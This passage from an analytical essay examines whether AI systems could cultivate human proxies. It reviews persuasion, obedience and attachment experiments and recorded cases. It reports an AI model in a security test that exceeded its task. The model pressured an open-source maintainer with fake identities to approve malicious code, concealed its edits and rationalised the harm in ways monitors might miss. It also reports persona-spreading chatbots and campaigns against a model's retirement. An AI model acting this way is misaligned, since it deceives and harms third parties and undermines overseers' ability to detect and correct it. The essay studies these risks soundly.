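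It is also hard to show that a system lacks such a tendency. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

A different objection applies to the popular-movement model. Shifting the opinions of a crowd, which is what persuasion experiments usually measure, is much easier than getting a chosen person to do a particular thing. A campaign could make millions of people slightly fonder of AI without giving any system control over a minister. Even a very popular system could not make its supporters approve a budget or open a locked server room.

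A patron does not always need a particular person, however. If the freight adviser could influence only one manager in fifty, it would still have about four useful managers among the two hundred, and it could concentrate on helping them. A popular movement could similarly carry people who already favoured the system into office. This works only where there are many candidates. In Bengio and colleagues' example, the country has one dictator, and if that person is among the forty-nine in fifty who resist, the system has to wait for a successor or try to influence the people around them.

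### How serious is the risk now?

Anthropic has published several ratings of the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe due to misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

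METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the new rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their own review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

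Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from outside use of the company's models than from use within the company, at least for the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appear only in certain contexts. This offers some reassurance about takeover but less about proxies, because a model used outside the company, such as the freight adviser, could favour compliant managers for years without causing anything close to a catastrophe.

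An earlier METR study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had a similar gap. It examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but explicitly left out the indirect undermining of human control, according to a summary of the study, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026).

A rating that depends on limited capabilities could also become outdated quickly. Anthropic says its models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Such automation could speed up the development of more capable systems.

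An AI system would need hidden proxies less if people chose to give it power openly. Some people already argue for this. Park and Tegmark quote the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who told a conference in Shanghai that people should embrace and prepare for "succession" by AI.

People can support giving AI more power without any AI system having influenced them, so this support does not make someone a proxy. Opponents can also answer an open proposal, and voters can reject it, which they cannot do with secret influence.

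## Experiments on whether people act for AI systems

Any AI system that worked through people would have to change their opinions, get them to make sacrifices or act dishonestly, or keep them attached for a long time. Researchers have tested each separately, mostly by paying people to talk to chatbots. They have found strong evidence that AI can change opinions, but much weaker evidence that it can get people to serve it for a long time.

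### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

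The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions about 12 points more than the control condition did. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Models persuaded best when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. This suggests that an AI system would not need to know people intimately to persuade them. But the models in these trials had only a few personal details and a short explanation of the person's view, while the freight adviser would have years of a manager's messages.

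Because skilled people can also change minds, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with paid persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, they analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human or AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how much more participants' opinions changed, on average, than the control group's.

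| Persuader | Change in points |
|---|---|
| AI systems | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. AI also won over 48% of the people who began on the other side, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

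Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were bad at noticing false ones.

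Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A patron therefore could not rely on a single conversation, but an AI adviser could talk to the same person every day.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of repeated influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Then, for eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

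The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation raised support for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion raised it by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention. But this cannot be the whole explanation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, yet they were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep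 using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid, openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the political danger of chatbots. Their result gives good reason to doubt that an AI system could easily build a mass movement by slipping arguments into everyday chats. It is less reassuring about the freight adviser, because the manager asks the adviser about budgets and software every day, which would give it plenty of chances to make its case. The adviser might not need to argue at all if its forecasts kept making the manager look good.

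### Getting people to act

A changed opinion is useful to a patron only if it affects what someone does. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI persuasion, argued that persuasion is often most dangerous when it changes attitudes, because attitudes are closer to what people do. Later experiments suggest a weaker link between attitudes and actions.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group that discussed something neutral. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher.

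The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

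The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but the signatures they produced came mainly from people who did. A patron that wanted action might therefore get more of it by finding people who already agreed than by converting opponents. That would suit an AI system with unwitting proxies, because it has to rely on people whose ambitions already serve its aims.

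Signing a petition takes very little effort. The experiments with expert persuaders also measured donations to Save the Children, but participants gave from a £1 bonus that the researchers had just offered them. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either.

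A patron might also want a proxy to do something dishonest. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. The reward ranged from £0.50 for reporting a one to £3 for reporting a six, and the researchers paid one in ten participants. Nobody could check an individual's roll, but honest reports would average 3.5 across a large group.

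People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already cheating. Others first read a short text, written by a language model or a person, that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. AI-written encouragement to cheat raised the average to 4.59 among people who did not know whether a person or an AI had written it, and to 4.61 among those who knew it came from an AI. Human-written encouragement to cheat had almost the same effect. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference.

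*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reported the same pattern in an earlier version of the experiment, which used an older model. Labelling advice as AI-written therefore probably would not stop people from acting on it. But people earned money by following the dishonest advice, and it may have worked mainly as an excuse to lie. These results offer little evidence that people would lie for an AI system when they had nothing to gain.

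People also cheat more when an AI does the cheating for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which 95% of people were honest when they did a task themselves, about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules, and only 12% to 16% when they instructed it another way. The AI was serving the person in this case, but a manager who would never falsify a forecast might let an AI adviser do it, and would then have something to hide.

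Testing obedience is different because the person gives something up by obeying. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans watched 20 coins disappear from a screen, one every second. They could press a button at any time and keep 10 cents for each coin left. The rule was to wait until a sign changed, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule had no penalty and harmed nobody.

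When the researchers told participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared with 63.9% when they said another participant had chosen it. People therefore seem about as willing to follow a pointless rule from an AI as from a stranger. But in earlier versions of the task, about 58% obeyed a rule that came from the experimenters. Many people may just follow whatever rule appears on the screen, in which case ChatGPT's authority had little effect.

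Of these experiments, the one in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) is closest to ordinary work. The researchers hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make iron pickaxes in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a human or an AI manager rated the player's skill and paid accordingly.

In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round. One AI manager, which followed rules based on human principles, paid 18 cents. Its workers considered their treatment just as fair, and the researchers found no clear loss of motivation. A second AI manager paid 11 cents, and its workers felt less fairly treated and were less motivated. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a poor rating less personally when it comes from a machine. When a human manager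 delivered ratings after seeing the first AI's recommendations, workers again resented being rated below their own estimate of their skill.

If people accept less from an AI than from a human, an AI patron could keep proxies for less than the formal models suggest. The evidence for this is weak, though. Given the study's margin of error, the first AI manager may have reduced motivation as much as the second did. The players also could not talk to one another, so they could not compare their pay or complain together.

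### Keeping people attached

A proxy who helps for years is much more useful to an AI system than one who helps once, but the longest trials of attachment to chatbots have lasted about a month.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their dependence at the start.

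This does not show that using ChatGPT made people dependent. Participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming attached may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants received $100 for completing the study, so their continued use is not evidence of attachment. Most showed little dependence. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

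Among the trial's heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations on topics people chose freely. People may therefore become attached to an AI system, such as an adviser at work, even if it doesn't act like a friend.

But acting like a friend seems to help. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

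People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people with the colder ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the warmth probably caused the difference. Participants grew more attached over time even though the warm versions became less appealing to them. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points.

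The researchers also asked about reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Warmth raised reliance by less than 3 points, while talking about personal and emotional subjects rather than politics raised it by almost 9. For a patron, what people confide may therefore matter more than how friendly the AI sounds, although relying on an AI's advice is quite different from doing things for the AI.

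### What these experiments leave out

None of the experiments created a human proxy in the full sense. The researchers chose what each AI system should try to achieve, and no participant gained a job, a budget or a vote that the system could later use. Unlike the freight adviser, the AI systems did not reserve their best help for people who did something for them. The Minecraft managers rewarded good work, but the work did not serve any aim of their own.

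The tasks were short and the stakes were low, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Someone who signs a petition after a seven-minute chat might refuse to risk a career for an AI system. But outside an experiment, a system could offer much more than a few dollars and build trust over years. Paying people to listen probably exaggerates how persuasive the systems are, as the eight-week trial suggests.

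*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier persuasion research was also narrow, mostly covering public policy and using participants in the United States and Britain. Someone who would change their mind about a tax might be much harder to persuade about a decision they understand well, such as which supplier to hire.

Since people set the aims in these trials, the results cannot show whether an AI system would try to cultivate proxies on its own. Testing that would require observing what the system chooses to do. But recent models often suspect they are being tested, so behaving well in a test is weaker evidence that they would behave well elsewhere.

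### How to test sustained service

A better experiment on human behavior would last for months and let people gain power. Researchers could recruit people to run small simulated freight businesses, let them keep some of the profits, and give each person an AI adviser. Every few weeks, the adviser would ask for something it did not need, such as fewer audits or access to more files.

In one group, the adviser would give its best forecasts only to people who agreed to its requests. The researchers would pair each person in a second group with someone in the first and give both the same quality of forecasts, whatever the second person decided. The two groups would then get equally good help overall, but the help would depend on compliance only in the first group.

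After several months, the most profitable participants in each group would join a committee that chose the next adviser. The researchers would show the members good evidence that a rival system was better. If members from the first group voted to keep the old adviser more often than members from the second, then rewarding compliance had given the adviser useful supporters. This could happen because the rewards changed people, or because people who were already compliant earned more and so joined the committee. To separate these explanations, the researchers could fill some committee seats by lottery.

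The researchers would need about 390 voters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in votes for the old adviser. If one participant in ten reached a committee, they would have to recruit almost 4,000 people per group.

Researchers would need to measure attachment separately. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) recommends a study long enough for the novelty to wear off, a record of contact, a planned interruption and a question about whether the relationship matters to the person. In the freight experiment, the researchers could switch the adviser off for two weeks and see who asked for it back. They could also tell some participants what the adviser was trying to achieve, then offer everyone a reward for reporting odd requests. That would show how large a reward it takes to get witting and unwitting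 proxies to report the adviser's requests.

Consent would be difficult, because people who knew exactly what the adviser rewarded would behave differently. The researchers could give a general warning instead. Participants in the eight-week persuasion trial knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But even a general warning could make people more suspicious than a real manager would be.

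Running the experiment in a real company would raise the stakes, but it would mean deliberately giving some employees worse advice. Those employees could lose promotions, and their customers and colleagues, who had never agreed to take part, could lose money. Some participants might find it hard to manage without the adviser afterwards. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout a four-week trial, and a study lasting months would need at least as much care.

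Publishing the results could also be dangerous. If the experiment worked, others could use a full description to build an AI system that cultivates proxies. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. The freight researchers could likewise withhold the adviser's instructions, but this would make their work harder for other scientists to check.

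## Recorded cases of AI systems enlisting people

Outside of experiments, people have campaigned for a chatbot, sent money to one and advertised their labour to AI agents. In July 2026 an AI model tried to trick a stranger into helping it. Five questions help to compare these cases with the threat model: who started each one, whether the AI system chose the person, what each side got, whether the system gained lasting power, and who noticed.

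### Users who spread "Spiral" personas

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting long mystical texts that their chatbots had written. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) traced the pattern by reading through hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand, perhaps thousands. Typically, a user announced that a chatbot had "awakened" as a character with its own name and personality. Soon nearly everything the user posted was about the character or written by it. Lopez calls the characters Spiral Personas because so many wrote about spirals.

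The users then took on projects for the personas. Some published "seeds", short prompts for bringing out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Others saved descriptions that would let a different AI model revive their persona, founded online forums or campaigned for AI rights. Many posted manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting the persona's ideas into the training data of future models. In one exchange between two personas, the messages switched to base64, an encoding that is easy for computers to read but not for people. The users were presumably passing on texts they could not read, which would have made them close to unwitting proxies, though they knew they were helping an AI.

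The users had come to ChatGPT for other reasons or had gone looking for a persona with someone else's seed, so the personas did not pick them. The vast majority of cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez thinks most of the users felt energized and hopeful, and that the personas had inflated their sense of importance. The personas got publicity and more copies of themselves.

A commenter under the post, apparently Lopez, mentioned 115 recorded cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. One reader asked for data to support Lopez's view that most of the relationships harmed the user. Another wanted to see whole conversations, because a strange message means less if the user has spent days encouraging it. Some thought the chatbots were only reflecting people's half-formed ideas back at them.

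Another reader compared the personas' texts to chain letters, which spread because they include instructions to copy them. The versions people copy most become the most common, even if nobody planned it. Lopez also thinks the personas' behaviour mostly emerged without a plan. GPT-4o could still have had a steady tendency to steer users towards spreading personas, but public posts aren't enough to determine whether it did, because they leave out the conversations in which users lost interest.

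Moderators removed many of the posts, and some users broke away after a persona told them a lie too obvious to believe. According to Lopez, the phenomenon subsided in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and some grieved as if they had lost a friend or lover. Within days, OpenAI made the old model available again to paying customers.

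Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had found a successful tactic by luck, and later became less sure. But there is no good evidence that the model organized anything. Customer protests can bring back a product that had no part in organizing them, as when Coca-Cola restored its old recipe in 1985. GPT-4o could, however, discuss its retirement with its supporters and help them write their protests. *The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, mentions death threats in which users passed on the model's own words to OpenAI's staff. This claim is second-hand, and the users may have asked the model for those words.

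OpenAI may have helped create the attachment. According to the same post, in April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that its safety team had flagged as excessively flattering, and people who tested it came back more often. OpenAI withdrew that version within days. A company that wants people to return to its product can create devoted users even if the product has no aims of its own.

The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. In February 2026 OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and this time protests did not bring it back. Even so, users had briefly made it harder for a company to switch off a model it owned. Lopez worries that future models will learn that such campaigns work, though they could equally learn that this one failed in the end.

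### Truth Terminal's donors

The AI model Truth Terminal attracted money as well as sympathy. Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher from New Zealand, trained it partly on conversations with other chatbots and gave it an account on the social network X in 2024. It posted crude jokes, ideas for a mock religion and appeals for money and computing power. In July the investor Marc Andreessen exchanged public messages with it and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency based on the mock religion, and the account promoted it. By mid-November the cryptocurrency's total nominal value was more than $1 billion. People had also sent coins to a digital wallet linked to the account, and its holdings were worth at least $1 million on paper.

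The account appealed to anyone who would read its posts, and its donors came forward on their own. Many stood to gain, because a coin was worth more if a famous AI account appeared to own it. The $1 billion figure is the price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins, and the owners could never have sold them all at that price.

Ayrey controlled the wallet and could decide which of the model's drafts to post, so the model had little power independent of Ayrey. Much of the public information about how it worked comes from Ayrey, who benefited from the attention.

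### Errands on RentAHuman

On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can advertise jobs and pay people to do them. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* gives deliveries, photography and attending events as examples. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani developed the site, which opened in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

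The largest figures come from the business. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user. The platform later counted more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The article's author, a legal commentator, signed up mostly out of curiosity.

Journalists found far more people looking for work than jobs on the site. The Ars Technica reporter tried to get work there for two days and earned nothing. Landes writes in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job to pick up a parcel drew 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it.

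JURIST points out that the AI agents usually act for a company or a developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes a listing in which an AI agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent might choose which applicant gets a job like this, but the aim was presumably David's. The job would take half an hour and would not give the worker any lasting influence, or the agent any lasting hold over the worker.

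The site could still make it easier for a misaligned AI system to get someone to do a physical task. The system could offer an ordinary fee without having to persuade anyone that its cause was good, and the worker might never ask what the job was for.

### Who is responsible for a crime the worker knew nothing about?

Krook worries that an AI agent could divide a crime into jobs that look harmless on their own. For example, it could hire one person to rent a van, another to drive it somewhere and a third to teach a customer to pick locks. None of them would know they were helping with a bank robbery.

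Under English law, which Krook mostly relies on, a serious crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act. Courts call someone who unknowingly carries out a crime an "innocent agent" and hold the person who directed the act responsible. In a sixteenth-century case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know it was poisoned and passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. But a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking about it could also be guilty.

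If a user told the AI agent to plan the robbery, the user is responsible. Responsibility is much harder to assign when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has hired people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended this, the workers may not have understood it, and the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can be guilty. There could then be a crime that no one is guilty of. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

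The gap is probably narrower than this example suggests. Some offences require only recklessness or negligence, and victims can often sue for compensation even if nobody has committed a crime. As more incidents become public, developers will also find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such behaviour.

Krook's paper makes users' liability look broader than it is, because it relies on a 1985 ruling that someone who joins in one crime can also be guilty of a further crime that they only foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected this rule in 2016. Prosecutors now have to show that the person intended to encourage or assist the further crime, although foresight can be evidence of intent.

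Krook proposes strict liability, which does not require proof of intent. It would apply to users and workers where the risks are common knowledge, and to developers where an AI agent harms the public. This makes more sense for developers and users than for workers. Developers and users can limit what an AI agent does, while the person carrying the Pepsi knows very little about the agent. A worker who later realized what a job had been for might also keep quiet if reporting it could lead to prosecution.

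None of this would affect the freight manager, who breaks no law by approving an AI adviser's requests and voting to keep it.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went far beyond the challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

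The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project that had nothing to do with the test. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

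The AI system targeted the maintainer, who refused to approve the code and so never became its proxy. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Maintainers had faced pressure from an AI before. Krook describes an AI agent that published a "personalized hit piece" about a coder who had rejected its code.

AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the test across 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One AI agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so the agents coordinated without a private channel.

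AISI discovered the incident on 28 July because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It had no monitoring designed to watch the AI agents while they worked.

Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules, but the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

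One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the test, since it had called the people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, checked this by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

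Järviniemi and colleagues think this is evidence that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding bad reasons to believe that its approach was acceptable. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even though they acknowledged the harm when asked. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it seemed to suspect more often that someone was testing its alignment.

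Anthropic's own investigation, published in October, found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident at the company. According to that analysis, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified.

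The July incident is the clearest evidence here that an AI system can decide without prompting to use a particular person. It also shows that asking a system whether it would manipulate someone may be a poor way to find out. But the model was pursuing its assigned task and sought only one approval from the maintainer. It did not try to make the maintainer richer or more influential, or to build a lasting relationship.

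### How close the cases come to the threat model

| Case | Who started it | Did the AI choose the person? | What each side got | Did the AI gain lasting power? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral Personas | Users, in conversation with GPT-4o | No | Users felt important and hopeful; the personas got publicity and copies | No sign of it | Users, moderators and Lopez |
| GPT-4o campaigns | Users, after OpenAI withdrew the model | No | Users got the model back; it stayed available for about six months | No | The public, from the start |
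| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | No, it appealed to everyone | Donors got attention and sometimes profit; the AI got money that Ayrey controlled | Little without Ayrey | The public, from the start |
| RentAHuman | The founders and the AI agents' users | Possibly, from among applicants | Workers got small fees, if any; users got errands done | No | The public, from the start |
| Mythos 5 | The model, during AISI's test | Yes | Neither side got anything | No | The maintainer and AISI's security team |

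None of these cases completes the four-step threat model. Mythos 5 came closest on the early steps, because it used methods that nobody had authorized and needed a person's approval to succeed. GPT-4o came closer on the later steps, because its supporters changed a company's decision. But it had not put those supporters in a position of power, and nobody has shown that it was trying to save itself. No AI system in these cases helped someone gain a job, a budget or a vote that the person then used to serve the system's aims.

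The record is also skewed towards people who wanted attention. Lopez could find only users who posted in public, and they were probably stranger and more devoted than most. By Lopez's figures, 190 million people used ChatGPT each day, so even 20,000 cases would have been about one user in 9,500. Ayrey and RentAHuman's founders had reasons to make their projects sound important. But someone like the freight manager would have nothing unusual to post about.

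AISI's count is more informative because it does not depend on anyone coming forward. After the alert, AISI staff reviewed all 122 runs, including those in which nothing had seemed wrong, so they could say how often the behaviour occurred in that test. Nobody can do this for the other cases.

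## What could reveal an AI system's human proxies

AISI has the most complete record of how AI systems treat the people who rely on them, though employers, banks, developers and governments each hold part of such a record. In the past, accounts, defectors, rivals, revolts and official inquiries exposed hidden patrons. All of these could still help expose an AI system's proxies, but investigators would often need different evidence.

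### Unexplained money and success

E. D. Morel could infer forced labour from shipping records because he knew what normal trade looked like. A person's success with an AI adviser is harder to explain, because the freight manager's results would look the same whether the adviser was honest or was rewarding the manager for access.

To tell the difference, investigators would need to compare the accuracy of the forecasts each manager received with that manager's decisions about the system. The company or the AI developer may have a log of the forecasts, which investigators could check against what actually happened. The company also knows who granted the system access, reduced its audits or approved its budget. Suppose the forecasts were off by 5% on average for managers who granted access and by 9% for those who refused. The gap could well have an innocent explanation, because access gives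 the system more data, which usually improves forecasts. The managers who granted access might also run regions where demand is easier to predict.

Investigators could test these explanations by replaying old requests to a copy of the system, giving it the same data each time and changing only the note on whether the manager had granted access. If the forecasts were worse when the note recorded a refusal, neither extra data nor an easy region could explain the difference.

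Money is easier to trace than good advice, because a bank, payment company or cryptocurrency exchange would have a record of any direct payment from an AI agent. Most such payments would be innocent, like the small fees on RentAHuman. A payment would be more suspicious if it was large for the work done and came shortly before a decision in the system's favour.

Registers of company ownership would help less. A British company must name anyone who holds more than a quarter of its shares or votes, or who otherwise has significant control over it. This rule is meant to identify the person behind a chain of companies. But an AI system cannot legally own shares, so if it made all the decisions for a company that a human proxy owned, the register would correctly name the proxy. Investigators would at least know whom to question. In the United States they often would not, because in March 2025 the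 Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a national register.

Britain is also planning tougher checks on political donations. In the ministerial statement *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference*, Reed (2026) cites Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament who was sentenced for bribery in 2025. Donation checks might catch money from an AI system. But if a chatbot merely gave one candidate better advice than it gave an opponent, that candidate might have nothing to declare.

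### Foreign-agent registration

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), one of the best-known laws against hidden patrons, allows people to work for a foreign patron but requires them to disclose it. According to the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, anyone who does political or public-relations work at the request or under the control of a "foreign principal" must register within ten days, unless an exemption applies. They must describe the agreement, list recent payments and state who owns and controls the principal, then update this information every six months.

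An AI system with its own aims would probably not count as a foreign principal. The Act applies the term to governments, political parties, organizations and people, and it describes a "person" as an individual or a combination of individuals. However, a foreign government that ran the AI system could be the principal. The Act is also hard to apply to unwitting proxies, because it defines political activity by what a person believes or intends, and its criminal penalties are for wilful violations. The freight manager's vote on which software to buy would not be political activity.

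Few people register even when they act for human patrons. Britain started a similar scheme in July 2025 for people who act on a foreign state's instructions, according to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*. Its public register had 11 entries in March 2026, as the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026), though the government keeps some registrations private. Nobody registered in the first six months of Nebraska's register for agents of hostile countries and terrorist groups, according to the state Attorney General's Office's *Report on the Administration of the Foreign Adversary and Terrorist Agent Registration* (2026).

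We can't tell from these numbers whether there were few foreign agents or many who didn't register. A register is most useful once something else has raised suspicion, because prosecutors can then charge a person with failing to register without proving that the work did harm. They have rarely done so. The US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) counted seven criminal FARA cases between 1966 and 2015. The law may also soon apply to fewer people. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the department plans to widen exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use.

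A rule could require any AI agent that hires or pays people to name the person or company responsible for it. An agent for which no one is responsible might then stand out. This would be more practical than requiring everyone who acts on an AI system's advice to register, which would be unworkable because it would include almost everyone who uses one.

### Disclosure by a proxy

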